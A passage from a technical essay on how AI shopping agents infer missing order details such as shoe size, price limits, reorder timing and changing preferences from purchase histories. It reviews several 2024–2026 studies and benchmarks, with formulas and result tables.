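$$\mu=\mu_C+\mu_A+\eta_R$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the customer's average size and $\mu_A$ is the article's offset, which starts near zero because most articles run true to size. The last term is zero if the customer keeps the article. It starts near −1 if they return it as too small and near +1 if they return it as too big. A customer with an average size of 42 would most likely keep a 42.5 in a shoe with an offset of half a size. If they buy a 42 and return it as too small, that is evidence in the model that about 43 would fit.

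The model learned from 14.5 million purchases of adult shoes by 3 million Zalando customers. For customers whose earlier orders were in the training data, it gave later orders and returns a much higher probability than the simpler model did, with an average log score of −1.83 against −3.32 (closer to zero is better). However, the two models were similarly accurate at recommending sizes, and both reached reasonable accuracy only by making no recommendation for a large share of purchases. Withholding recommendations when the model's estimates were uncertain improved accuracy slightly, but left recommendations for only 13% of purchases.

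A shopping agent will probably face the same trade-off. It can fill in the size with some confidence when the customer has kept several pairs from the same brand, but otherwise it will often have to ask. Other signals can let it fill in the size slightly more often. *Tailor* (2024) recommends sizes in a luxury fashion marketplace from purchase history and finds that adding the items customers put in their shopping bags improves both accuracy and the number of customers it can serve. This is useful for expensive clothes because most people rarely buy them.

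A customer with a long purchase history may never have bought the type of product they now want. *A Deep Learning System for Predicting Size and Fit in Fashion E-Commerce* (2019) treats a customer's first order from a new clothing category as a separate problem. Its simplest comparison method uses the sizes kept across all customers in that category. An agent can reasonably use this data to decide the order in which it lists sizes, but it is weak evidence for buying a particular size.

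### What recent searches add

Before the agent can choose a size, it may need to know whether "boots" means women's ankle boots or boots for a toddler. In *IntentTune*, Aiyappa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested ways to work this out at eBay. They gave a language model a vague search such as "boots" and the user's searches from the past month, and asked it to infer the missing gender, age group, size and product category. They compared this with using the user's account profile, and with choosing the category that eBay shoppers in general would most likely want.

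The test paired 30 vague searches with 30 active users, and people labeled the most likely meaning of each of the 900 pairs.

| Missing detail | General demand | Account profile | Past searches | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38.7% | 38.7% | 74.1% | 40.2% |
| Age group | 67.4% | 65.0% | 83.3% | 84.7% |
| Size | Not tested | Not tested | 74.3% | About 79% |

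The last column comes from the label counts that Aiyappa and colleagues report. Past searches clearly help with gender. For age group, a system that answered "adult" every time would have done slightly better than the language model. For size, the most common label was "unspecified", meaning the human labelers couldn't tell either. The 79% figure assumes that each of the 707 "unspecified" labels belongs to a different pair, which seems likely since the label rules out a size.

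The 74.3% for size is therefore weak evidence that searches can supply a shoe size. The labels are more informative, because they suggest that even a person who reads the user's searches, profile and chosen filters usually can't determine the size. Past searches did better with categories, correctly narrowing the candidates to a single category in 68.5% of cases.

The account's gender field did no better than general demand, possibly because people also shop for partners and children. Their recent searches at least show what they have been looking for this month.

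### Price limit

A past purchase at price $p$ shows only that $W \ge p$, where $W$ is the most the customer would have paid for the item that day. A customer who paid $13 for a bag of coffee might have refused to pay $14, or might have been willing to pay $30.

Suppose the eight bags of coffee cost $11, $12, $12, $13, $13, $14, $14 and $19. The median is $13, and the range is $11 to $19. The agent can reasonably use the median to decide which bags to show first. It can use the range to justify pointing out that a $28 bag costs much more than usual.

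Neither figure justifies a limit. The record gives no sign that the customer would refuse a $20 bag, and the single $19 purchase doesn't show that they would pay that much every time, since that bag may have been larger or a treat. The agent should at least compare prices per ounce before calculating anything.

The range is also less stable than it looks. If the next price followed the same pattern as the previous $n$ prices, with no ties, it would fall within their range with probability

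$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

If a customer's habits haven't changed, the price of their next purchase has a 78% chance of falling within the range of their last eight prices, but only a 50% chance of falling within the range of their last three. Even with eight past purchases, the customer would go outside the range about once in every five purchases.

To estimate a customer's upper price limit, the agent needs to know what they turned down. Some shops have partial evidence of this in their browsing records. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Taobao shopping records to pair each purchased product with an alternative from the same category that the customer had considered at the time. If a customer compared a $13 bag with a $19 one and bought the cheaper one, the agent has more evidence than the $13 price alone, but the customer may have preferred the taste. A message such as "too expensive"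 is much better evidence, and the agent should save it with the price and the product.

Budgets also vary by category. The same person may buy the cheapest coffee and $180 running shoes, so the median price across all their orders would be a poor estimate of their budget for either. If the customer has never bought shoes from the shop, the agent could check whether they usually buy near the bottom or the top of the price range in other categories, which might help it sort the first page of results.

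A limit the customer states should override any estimate from past orders. Sun and colleagues trained their system to put current requirements ahead of conflicting conclusions from past behavior, so "under $30" would count for more than a history of $60 purchases. If the customer hasn't stated a limit and the agent needs one to pay, it should ask, because a spending limit is also a form of permission, which past purchases don't give.

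### When to reorder, and how much

For repeat purchases such as coffee, an agent also has to decide how many bags to buy. If it restocks the kitchen without being asked, it must estimate when the coffee will run out.

A long-standing model treats a customer's purchases as random events that occur at a personal average rate. The rates differ between customers according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. The statistician Andrew Ehrenberg applied this model to household purchases in 1959. If a customer has made $k$ purchases in time $t$, the estimate of their rate is

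$$\hat{\lambda}=\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+t}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from other customers and work like the pseudo-counts for brands. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$ weeks, an average of one order every four weeks. A customer with eight orders in 16 weeks gets an estimated rate of 10/24 a week, or one order every 2.4 weeks. A new customer with one order in their first week gets 3/9 a week, or one order every three weeks. Without the prior, the agent would expect the new customer to order weekly.

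The model also gives the chance of at least one order in the next $h$ weeks:

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta+t}{\beta+t+h}\right)^{\alpha+k}$$

The customer with eight orders has a 55% chance of ordering within two weeks. That may be enough to justify a reminder, but it is a weak basis for sending coffee the customer didn't ask for.

The model assumes that a purchase is as likely the day after a delivery as three weeks later, when the bag is nearly empty, which is clearly wrong for groceries. *Buy It Again* (2018), by Rahul Bhagat and colleagues at Amazon, modifies the model to lower the expected rate just after a purchase and raise it as the product's usual reorder time approaches.

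Quantity and timing depend on each other. A customer who buys two bags of coffee every four weeks uses it at the same rate as one who buys a bag every two weeks, but they want different orders. The agent should therefore take the usual quantity from the sizes of past orders. The most common value or the median is better than the mean, which one large order can distort and which may be a fraction, such as 1.4 bags, that a shop can't supply. The agent can then check that quantity against the time since the last order. If someone who buys a bag every two weeks asks for more coffee after three days, they may have guests, and the same quantity as last time may be too small.

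A customer who says "order more coffee" has already decided when to buy, so a prediction that they shouldn't need any yet is no reason to refuse or delay the order.

### Values that appear often, once or never

Counting works when the missing value is already in the history, but an agent also has to handle customers who have bought something only once or never bought anything like it. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces MPT, a benchmark for testing these cases. It has 4,695 test instances based on 459 histories, which average 15.2 past sessions each.

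In each instance, a user makes a request such as "Book a flight for my trip" and leaves out a detail that reflects a preference. The agent has to produce a tool call with that detail filled in. Suppose the missing detail is the flight class:

- In *Preference Recall* (1,375 instances), economy class appears several times in the history, and the agent can reuse it.
- In *Preference Induction* (1,944 instances), economy class appears only once. The agent has to check whether other choices, such as a cheap restaurant, support the same preference.
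- In *Preference Transfer* (1,376 instances), the history contains no flight class at all. The agent has to infer one from restaurants, rental cars and other choices.

Yoon and colleagues tested five language models with full-history prompting, with retrieval and with several memory systems. The memory systems included Mem0, LangMem, which keeps a structured profile, and A-MEM, which stores linked notes and updates them over time. PREFINE is their own method. The scores below are for "context-free" requests, in which the user supplies no other details. They are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both wrong and missing values. Each cell gives the score for OpenAI's GPT-5, then the average for all five models.

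| Method | Value seen often | Value seen once | Value never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 52.7 / 49.2 | 48.1 / 39.2 | 21.2 / 17.5 |
| Retrieval | 32.2 / 31.4 | 39.3 / 30.4 | 17.5 / 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 38.2 / 40.8 | 45.5 / 37.3 | 19.9 / 15.7 |
| LangMem | 47.8 / 44.6 | 50.7 / 43.0 | 22.3 / 16.5 |
| A-MEM | 61.4 / 64.0 | 58.5 / 55.6 | 19.6 / 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 82.3 / 77.6 | 76.2 / 71.7 | 39.9 / 32.3 |

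Perhaps the most surprising result is in the first column, where GPT-5 scored only 52.7 even though it had the entire history and the value appeared in it repeatedly. Simple counting would solve many of these cases if the agent knew which field to count. Retrieval did worse, probably because a request like "Book a flight for my trip" doesn't resemble the past messages that reveal how much the user likes to spend.

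Scores were higher when the conversation supplied some of the other details, such as the departure city. GPT-5 then averaged 77.2 across the three cases with PREFINE, compared with 58.8 with the full history. Those scores include details that the user stated, so they are a weaker measure of how well the agent filled the gaps.

### How PREFINE proposes, checks and revises a preference

PREFINE keeps one short written hypothesis about the user and updates it after every session. A language model proposes a new hypothesis from the old one, the latest conversation and the tool calls made in it. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the proposal against the whole history. The proposal must be supported by the evidence, general enough to reuse, helpful for making a decision and consistent over time. If it fails, the model revises it using the feedback and checks it again, up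 to five times.

In one of the paper's examples, a user rents a compact car in the seventh session. The model proposes that the user "prefers compact cars". The check rejects this because it is based on one session and just repeats the value in the tool call. The revision, "prefers budget-friendly options", fits the user's choices in all seven sessions, so it replaces the old hypothesis. When the user later asks for a flight, the agent chooses economy class, although no earlier session involved flights.

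The checking step accounts for most of the improvement. Yoon and colleagues tested versions of the method on three of the smaller models, again with context-free requests. Full-history prompting scored 29.7. Proposing a hypothesis without checking it lowered the score to 21.5, and five rounds of unchecked revision lowered it to 13.4. With the check, one round of revision scored 55.7 and five rounds scored 57.9. A builder who wants to save money could therefore keep the check and use fewer rounds.

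Once written, the hypothesis adds an average of only 26 tokens to a request. Updating it takes about 8,900 tokens per session, slightly fewer than Mem0 uses.

However, the check is lenient enough to accept a broad conclusion from a single search. In a longer example, a user looks for a film with a rating of six. The check rejects two hypotheses about films, then passes one that the user "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones". Later sessions happen to support it, with a compact car, a cheap restaurant and a one-star hotel. If the user had next booked an expensive hotel, the agent would have started from a wrong assumption. When Yoon and colleagues reviewed the final hypotheses by hand, 82.8% captured at least one of the user's labeled preferences.

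Conflicting evidence also makes missing details harder to estimate. When the value had never appeared and some past choices conflicted with it, PREFINE scored 17.4 on those details, against 12.3 for the full history. Most shoppers' records contain such conflicts. A single sentence about the user also lacks a scope field like HabitusMem's, so a preference for cheap coffee could easily affect the choice of running shoes.

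### What MPT can say about shopping

MPT covers only five types of preference: cheap options, expensive options, films and music by a particular celebrity, energy-saving settings on home appliances, and bookings for one person. The tasks mostly involve services such as flights, hotels, restaurants and heating, and none involves a shoe size or a pack of coffee. The closest thing to a brand is a recurring airline, which appears among the Recall cases.

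Many of the users are also artificial. One of the three source datasets has no user identifiers, so Yoon and colleagues grouped separate dialogues that expressed the same preference and treated them as one person's history. They then added conflicting sessions to some histories but always gave the main preference more support, whereas a real household may not have a main preference.

The Transfer scores depend on the further assumption that someone who chooses cheap restaurants and compact cars also wants to fly economy. Nineteen annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for cheap and expensive options 89.7% of the time, but they did not judge whether a person who saves money on dinner also saves it on flights. The benchmark would count a shopper who buys cheap coffee and expensive shoes as an error.

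The benchmark includes cases in which the order history supports no preference for the missing detail, and the agent loses points if it fills in the detail anyway. This is useful to test because an agent that always produces an answer will sometimes buy the wrong product when it should have asked.

### Learning from what customers bought and corrected

Shops can also train an agent on their own records instead of on invented users. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, using logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Their method, LOFA, trains the agent in two stages.

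The first stage uses about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent receives the conversation, the user's profile and shopping memory, and the products that the search returned, and ranks the products. Its reward is higher the closer the purchased item is to the top. The second stage uses what customers said next. If a customer replied "only ones that can be delivered today", a copy of the model receives that reply and scores how likely each word of a new answer is given the reply. The agent, which doesn't receive the reply, learns to write answers that the copy scores as likely.

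Of the 8,249 customer reactions that Zhang and colleagues collected for this stage, 5,413 (about two-thirds) added a requirement that the agent could have inferred from the profile, the context or common sense. This suggests that customers often correct a shopping agent for missing something it could have inferred. But a language model assigned these labels after reading the customer's reply, and a requirement can look obvious in hindsight.

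| Test result | Qwen3-8B before training | After training on purchases | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased item ranked first | 26.8% | 41.1% | 42.1% |
| Purchased item in the top ten | 61.0% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Problem in the customer's reply resolved | 54.7% | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| Same, for requirements the agent could have inferred | 46.1% | 49.5% | 53.3% |

Training on purchases greatly improved the ranking of products but helped less with requirements the agent could have inferred. Even after both training stages, the agent missed nearly half of those requirements. The experiments varied the training but not the records, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the user's profile or memory.

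The success figures may also overstate the agent's performance, because the same language model found the problems in the logs and judged whether new answers resolved them. In the delivery example, the original reply listed clothing sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent recommended sets from two of the same brands and claimed that fast delivery was available. The judge accepted this as a solution, though nothing in the example shows that the sets could arrive the same day.

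Sun and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem at Taobao, where several products often meet every stated requirement and differ only in preferences the customer never mentioned. They trained a model to judge shopping agents' answers, with extra training in the last stage on pairs of such products. This raised its accuracy by 5.1 points over ordinary training of the same length. When they used a larger version of the judge to train a shopping agent, customer satisfaction rose by 2.3 percentage points in a 14-day trial.

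Training with the specialized judge raised the agent's score for matching personal preferences from 0.486 to 0.529, a smaller gain than on its other scores. Its answer quality reached 0.879 on the same scale. Training with a general-purpose judge calibrated by experts brought the preference score to nearly the same level, 0.528. The specialized judge seems to have made the agent better at shopping in general but added little to its ability to tell what a particular customer would want.

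## Checking whether an old preference still holds

Past orders are a good guide only while they still match what the customer wants. A preference can stop holding for three reasons, and an agent has to check a different place for each.

Tastes change. Someone who has bought dark roast for two years may start to find it bitter and switch to a lighter coffee. They may never tell the agent, but their searches and orders will probably show the change eventually.

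Circumstances also change when a customer moves, gets a diagnosis, has a baby or loses a job. A customer diagnosed with coeliac disease may still like their usual pasta but can no longer eat it. Their order history won't reflect the diagnosis until they buy something different, so the agent may have to infer it from a conversation about another subject.

Sometimes the product changes even though the customer hasn't. A roaster might cut its bag from 16 ounces to 12 and still charge $13, which raises the price per ounce by a third. A cereal maker might add almonds to a recipe. These changes are the easiest to detect, because the shop already has the information. If the agent saves a copy of the listing with each order, ordinary software can compare its ingredients, dimensions and unit price with those in today's listing.

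### Giving older orders less weight

A simple way to follow changing tastes is to count recent orders more heavily. With a half-life of $h$ months, an order that is $a$ months old gets the weight

$$w(a)=\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{a/h}$$

The agent can use these weights in the pseudo-count formula for brands instead of counting each order as one. Suppose a customer bought coffee A six times about eighteen months ago and coffee B twice last month. With equal weights and one pseudo-count for each of four options, A has a 58% chance of being the right choice and B has 25%. With a six-month half-life, the six orders of A count as only 0.75 of an order and the two orders of B as 1.78, so the estimates change to 27% for A and 43% for B.

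The best half-life depends on how often people buy the product. For someone who buys coffee monthly, a six-month half-life limits the total weight to about nine orders, however long the history. For someone who buys shoes every six months, the limit is two orders. A builder should therefore choose a half-life for each type of product, using the same hidden-order test as for pseudo-counts.

No half-life works well when a preference moves steadily in one direction. Suppose a parent bought a child's shoes in size 28 eighteen months ago, size 29 twelve months ago and size 30 six months ago. The child has gone up one size every six months, so the next pair should probably be a 31. A six-month half-life gives the orders weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent picks size 30, or 29.4 if it takes a weighted average. Changing the half-life can't produce 31, because the result is always a past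 size or an average of past sizes.

Fitting a line through the sizes would give 31, but the agent should do this only if it has reason to expect a trend. Children's feet grow, while an adult who bought a 9, a 9.5 and a 10 may just have bought from three brands. *MEMOIR* (2026), which studies changing preferences in Amazon reviews, offers the untested hypothesis that assuming a steady direction may suit customers with a clear trend but fail to help, or even harm, those who go back and forth. Even for the child, three orders are little evidence, and growth will eventually slow.

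Some records shouldn't count for less as they age. If a customer mentioned a peanut allergy once, three years ago, the agent should treat it as seriously now as it did then.

### Comparing recent choices with long-term habits

A half-life gives the agent one estimate but no warning that something has changed. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, keep two averages and compare them. If $p_t$ is the latest value of a preference, the method computes

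$$SW_t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}p_i$$

$$EMA_t=\beta\,EMA_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,p_t$$

$$\hat{w}_t=\lambda\,SW_t+(1-\lambda)\,EMA_t$$

The sliding window $SW_t$ is the plain average of the last $W$ values. The exponential average $EMA_t$ changes more slowly, because it keeps a share $\beta$ of its previous value at each step. The final estimate $\hat{w}_t$ mixes the two, and $\lambda$ sets how much the sliding window counts.

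Suppose a customer paid $12 for each of four bags of coffee and then $18 for each of the next two. With $W=2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the recent average is $18, the long-term average is $14.16 and the combined estimate is $16.08. The method divides the $3.84 gap between the two averages by a measure of how much they vary, and treats the preference as changed when the result passes a threshold. The result doesn't show the reason for the change, which may be that the customer moved to better coffee or that the shop raised the price of the old one.

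Adding the method to four memory systems improved their answers to LoCoMo's questions about time. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, F1 scores rose by 3.2 to 6.4 points, and the best system's score rose from 17.55 to 23.23. The sliding-window and exponential averages both seem to matter. On a combined measure of answer quality, that system scored 22.35 with the complete method, 15.36 without the sliding window and 14.05 without the exponential average.

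These results are weak evidence that the method would work for shopping, because the preferences were for the tone, length, emotion, density and formality of the assistant's replies. LoCoMo's questions are about past conversations, so some of the gain may come from replies that are closer to the reference answers in length and wording. A shop could still use the gap between the averages as a simple signal that a customer's preferred price or quantity has changed. The method would not solve the problem of the child's shoes, since any average of sizes 28, 29 and 30 is at most 30.

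### Changes that the customer never announces

Averages can reveal a change only after it affects what someone buys. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can notice a change earlier, from a remark that invalidates an old memory without openly contradicting it. The benchmark has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, with three queries per scenario. Language models wrote the scenarios, and members of the research team reviewed them. Each chat history contains 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated to the change.

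In half the scenarios, which the paper calls Type I, both statements concern the same attribute. One user says they live in Seattle, then months later mentions setting up power and water at a flat they have rented in Portland. In a grocery version, a customer might say "I have whole milk in my coffee every morning," and months later ask how to stop the oat milk in their morning coffee from curdling. If they then say "add milk to my order," whole milk is probably wrong.

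In Type II scenarios, a change in another part of the user's life undermines the old memory. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, which makes cycling impractical even though the user hasn't mentioned commuting. In shopping, a parent might buy a peanut butter cereal every fortnight for the children's lunches, then later ask how to store an adrenaline pen that an allergist has prescribed for the youngest. The agent should stop reordering the cereal, even though the message doesn't mention food.

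Chao and colleagues test each scenario with three kinds of query, shown here with the milk example:

- *State Resolution* asks directly whether the old information still holds: "Does this customer still have whole milk in their coffee?"
- *Premise Resistance* assumes that it does: "Since this customer drinks whole milk, which brand should they buy?"
- *Implicit Policy Adaptation* makes an ordinary request that depends on the new information: "Add milk to my order."

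The third is closest to what a shopping agent receives. An agent's own software can easily create the second, for example by copying "prefers whole milk" from a profile into the instructions for a product search, so it is less artificial than it may look.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before Type II. The five memory systems and CUPMEM, a design by Chao and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini, which is older and weaker than the other models in the table.

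| Model or memory system | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
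| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-MEM | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the existing systems. It recognized 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but rejected the false assumption in only 30% of the same scenarios. An agent can therefore answer correctly that a customer has switched to oat milk, yet still look for whole milk when instructed to.

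Only LightMem clearly improved on GPT-4o-mini alone. Zep's failure is perhaps the most surprising, because Zep records when each fact is valid and marks facts as outdated when later ones contradict them. The remarks in STALE don't openly contradict anything, so they may never trigger that update.

LightMem's records show that it often found the relevant memories but rarely marked old ones for updating. For direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but the old information ranked first 88.2% of the time. When a new statement arrived, the related old memory was among LightMem's three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, yet it judged that only 3.3% of those old memories needed an update. In one scenario, the user had worried about coastal damp and frost getting in around the windows, then later described sweeping red grit off stucco and watering desert plants. Asked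 what to prioritize around the house, the assistant still recommended sealing the windows, which could have led a shopping agent to order sealant.

Newer systems have done much better on the harder half of the benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) reports overall scores of 91.15% and 90.10% on two groups of 64 Type II scenarios, using a Gemini model. A simpler baseline scored 78.13% and 70.31% on the same groups.

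### How CUPMEM retires old memories

CUPMEM decides which memories still hold when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the adrenaline pen, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It extracts possible changes from the conversation and assigns each to a place in a fixed list of topics. The allergy would go under health.
2. It updates memories in the same place, then predicts which other topics the change might affect. A child's allergy could affect the family's food preferences, so the cereal becomes a candidate for review. A limited search of all other memories catches some that the prediction misses.
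3. A language model judges each candidate. It can keep the memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a request arrives, CUPMEM checks what the request assumes. It answers from active memories, treats stale ones as history and blocks assumptions that no longer hold.

The "unknown" option is especially useful for shopping. The agent has good reason to stop buying the peanut butter cereal, but it can't tell from the allergy which cereal the family wants instead. Without this option, it would have to keep the old choice or guess a new one.

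This design raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better handling of direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II, well below Gemini-3.1-pro with no memory system. The automated judge rejected about 17% of the answers to these requests that people accepted in a separate check, but correcting for this wouldn't close the gap. CUPMEM also cost about $0.37 per scenario, against $0.02 for LightMem. A shop would have to write its own topic list, since CUPMEM's covers broad areas such as health, finances and transport but has no separate entry for a shoe size or a coffee machine.

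Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so a system that treated every old memory as doubtful would do well on the direct questions. But as a shopping assistant, it would annoy users by questioning preferences that haven't changed.

### When the old preference stays in view

Agents also make mistakes when the customer has stated the new preference plainly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Valid Memory Selection, one of its five tasks on how assistants misuse memory. In this task, a user updates, reverses or replaces a preference during a conversation of about ten turns. For example, one user dislikes music theory and later wants to study chord progressions. The benchmark scores whether the answer is correct and whether it still follows the outdated preference.

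| Memory given to the model | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: follows old preference | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: follows old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 27.8% | 56.2% | 77.7% | 16.3% |
| Similarity retrieval | 30.4% | 59.3% | 78.3% | 22.0% |
| Mem0 | 32.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 41.4% |
| A-MEM | 24.0% | 64.9% | 73.4% | 23.8% |
| LightMem | 24.1% | 69.9% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
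| SuperMemory | 42.0% | 53.1% | 73.4% | 25.1% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of memory system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the old preference least often when it read the whole conversation, and every memory system in the table made this error more common.

An old preference causes many of its errors when the system retrieves it alongside the new one. With Qwen3-8B, answers were correct in 53.1% of the cases where Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference, but in 26.4% of those where it retrieved both. A-MEM retrieved both in nearly every case, and 24.1% of those answers were correct. Sometimes the old preference affects only part of an answer. When a user asked for books on Indian classical music theory, the assistant recommended suitable ones but linked them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

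When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" after it answered, its accuracy on this task fell with every memory setup they tried. A general warning not to let preferences override evidence or the needs of the task wasn't a good solution either, because it reduced performance by 13–21% on tasks where the assistant should have used a preference.

Removing the old version from the prompt is probably more reliable. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search methods on 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the test questions. Favoring recent entries ranked the current version first for 78.4%, and sorting the two closest matches by date did so for 92.5%. But the old version usually remained in the top five results, where the answering model could still read it.

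Murshed compared two memory stores that returned the same top result for every question, one that kept all the old versions and one that removed them. When the model couldn't see any dates, accuracy differed between the stores by 29.5 points with one answering model and 65.6 with another. The test used facts about the world rather than preferences, and a sports team is easier to match across two statements than a taste in coffee. Still, a builder who checks only whether the newest preference ranks first could miss most of the problem.

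### Keeping a lasting preference after one departure

An agent can also drop an old preference too soon. Suppose a customer has bought coffee A once a month for six months, then buys B. An agent that always follows the latest order will now buy B, although the customer may only have wanted a change or found A out of stock.

A short half-life has the same effect. One month after the order of B, a six-month half-life gives B a weight of 0.89 and the six orders of A a combined weight of 3.64, so A stays well ahead. With a one-month half-life, B gets 0.50 and A gets 0.49. If the half-life is no longer than the time between orders, the latest order outweighs all the earlier ones combined, no matter how many there were.

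*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that penalizes agents both for relying on outdated information and for discarding information that still holds. Its 234 scenarios cover shopping, personal finance and research. In some, a value has changed or a temporary exception has ended, and the agent must notice. In others, which the paper calls "anti-trap" scenarios, the earlier decision is still correct, and an agent that discards it will answer wrongly.

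The StateMem system uses a compromise that would suit a shop. It records which memories depend on which others. When a memory changes, StateMem marks those that depend on it "needs_recheck" but leaves them active, and the answering model receives both the flag and the reason for it. If a customer buys a new coffee machine, StateMem would flag their usual grind but not their usual coffee brand.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. That is still low. However, a version that adds one model call to an existing memory system raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six systems. Fan and colleagues attribute 15 to 32 of those points to tracking changes rather than to giving the model more text.

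The agent should also be able to restore a preference it has retired. *EvalMem* (2026) found that questions involving rollbacks, in which a changed state returns to an earlier one, were the hardest group in its benchmark of changing information, with 47.3% accuracy. Restoring a preference is easier if the agent marks old records as superseded instead of overwriting them. Overwriting also lets small errors accumulate, because each rewrite builds on the last one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) measured this problem in agents' notes about their tasks and found that performance improved when the system could no longer rewrite entries in place.

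### Signs that a record needs rechecking

Before using a record to fill a gap, an agent can look for signs like these:

- The customer has gone much longer than usual without buying the product. If someone who bought coffee every two weeks has ordered none for three months, they may have found another brand, bought it elsewhere or given up coffee.
- Two or more recent orders differ from the habit in the same way. One different order is weaker evidence, and it may have been a gift or a one-off purchase.
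- The customer has removed the item from the cart, returned it or searched for alternatives since the last order.
- The customer has mentioned a move, an illness, a new baby, a pet, a job change or a new appliance. The agent should recheck the records that depend on it, such as the delivery address after a move or the grocery budget after a job loss.
- The product has a new recipe, size, version or price, or the shop has stopped selling it.
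- The record was likely to expire from the start. Children's sizes, puppy food and supplies for an injury all have a limited life, so the agent can save a date for rechecking when it creates the record. For a child's shoes, six months would be reasonable.

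## Working out which person on a shared account is buying

Two orders that break a buyer's habit may look like a change of taste even though someone else in the household placed them. An agent that gives recent orders more weight would then start choosing for the wrong person. To avoid this, it has to estimate who each past order was for and who the current request is for.

### How many people share an account

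In *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published the Amazon orders of 5,027 US customers with their answers to a survey. The survey included questions about how many people log in and place orders through the account and how many people are in the household.

| Number of people | Order through the account | Are in the household |
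|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 19.6% |
| 4 or more | 2.8% | 25.0% |

About 30% of these customers shared their account. Since only 23.9% lived alone, at least 46% must have lived with other people but been the only one ordering on the account. Many of them probably buy clothes and groceries for the rest of the household, and an agent can't detect this by counting logins.

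The sample isn't typical of the country. The customers came from two online research platforms, and only 3.1% of them were 65 or older, compared with 22.2% of US adults. About a fifth of survey respondents declined to share their orders, so the table leaves them out. People who share an account may have had more reason to decline, in which case the 30% would be too low.

Purchases on mixed accounts also reveal less about the account holder, at least in some respects. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, trained simple models to predict customers' personal attributes from the types of product they had bought. They compared 898 "single purchasers", who lived alone and did not share their account, with the other 3,350 customers. The model for predicting whether a customer was male would rank a randomly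 chosen man above a randomly chosen woman about 96% of the time among single purchasers and about 87% of the time among the others.

The difference was larger for diabetes, at 82% against 60%, but this is weaker evidence. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, so some customers counted as diabetic because of a relative. The test also used only a fifth of the customers, which would include about a dozen single purchasers with diabetes. Five of the twelve attributes, including all three racial categories, were easier to predict for the other customers than for single purchasers. Relatives often have the same racial background, so their purchases may have given the model more useful data.

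### Two shoe sizes on one account

Suppose an account holds nine shoe orders. Five are in size 38, including one pair of running shoes, and four are in size 44, including three pairs of running shoes. The average size is about 41, which fits nobody in the house. By order count, 38 is the most likely size, with a probability of 5/9.

If someone now asks for "running shoes", the agent should update that estimate with Bayes' rule:

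$$P(44\mid \text{running})=\frac{P(\text{running}\mid 44)\,P(44)}{P(\text{running}\mid 44)\,P(44)+P(\text{running}\mid 38)\,P(38)}$$

Three of the four pairs in size 44 were running shoes, as was one of the five pairs in size 38, so this gives

$$\frac{\frac34\cdot\frac49}{\frac34\cdot\frac49+\frac15\cdot\frac59}=\frac34$$

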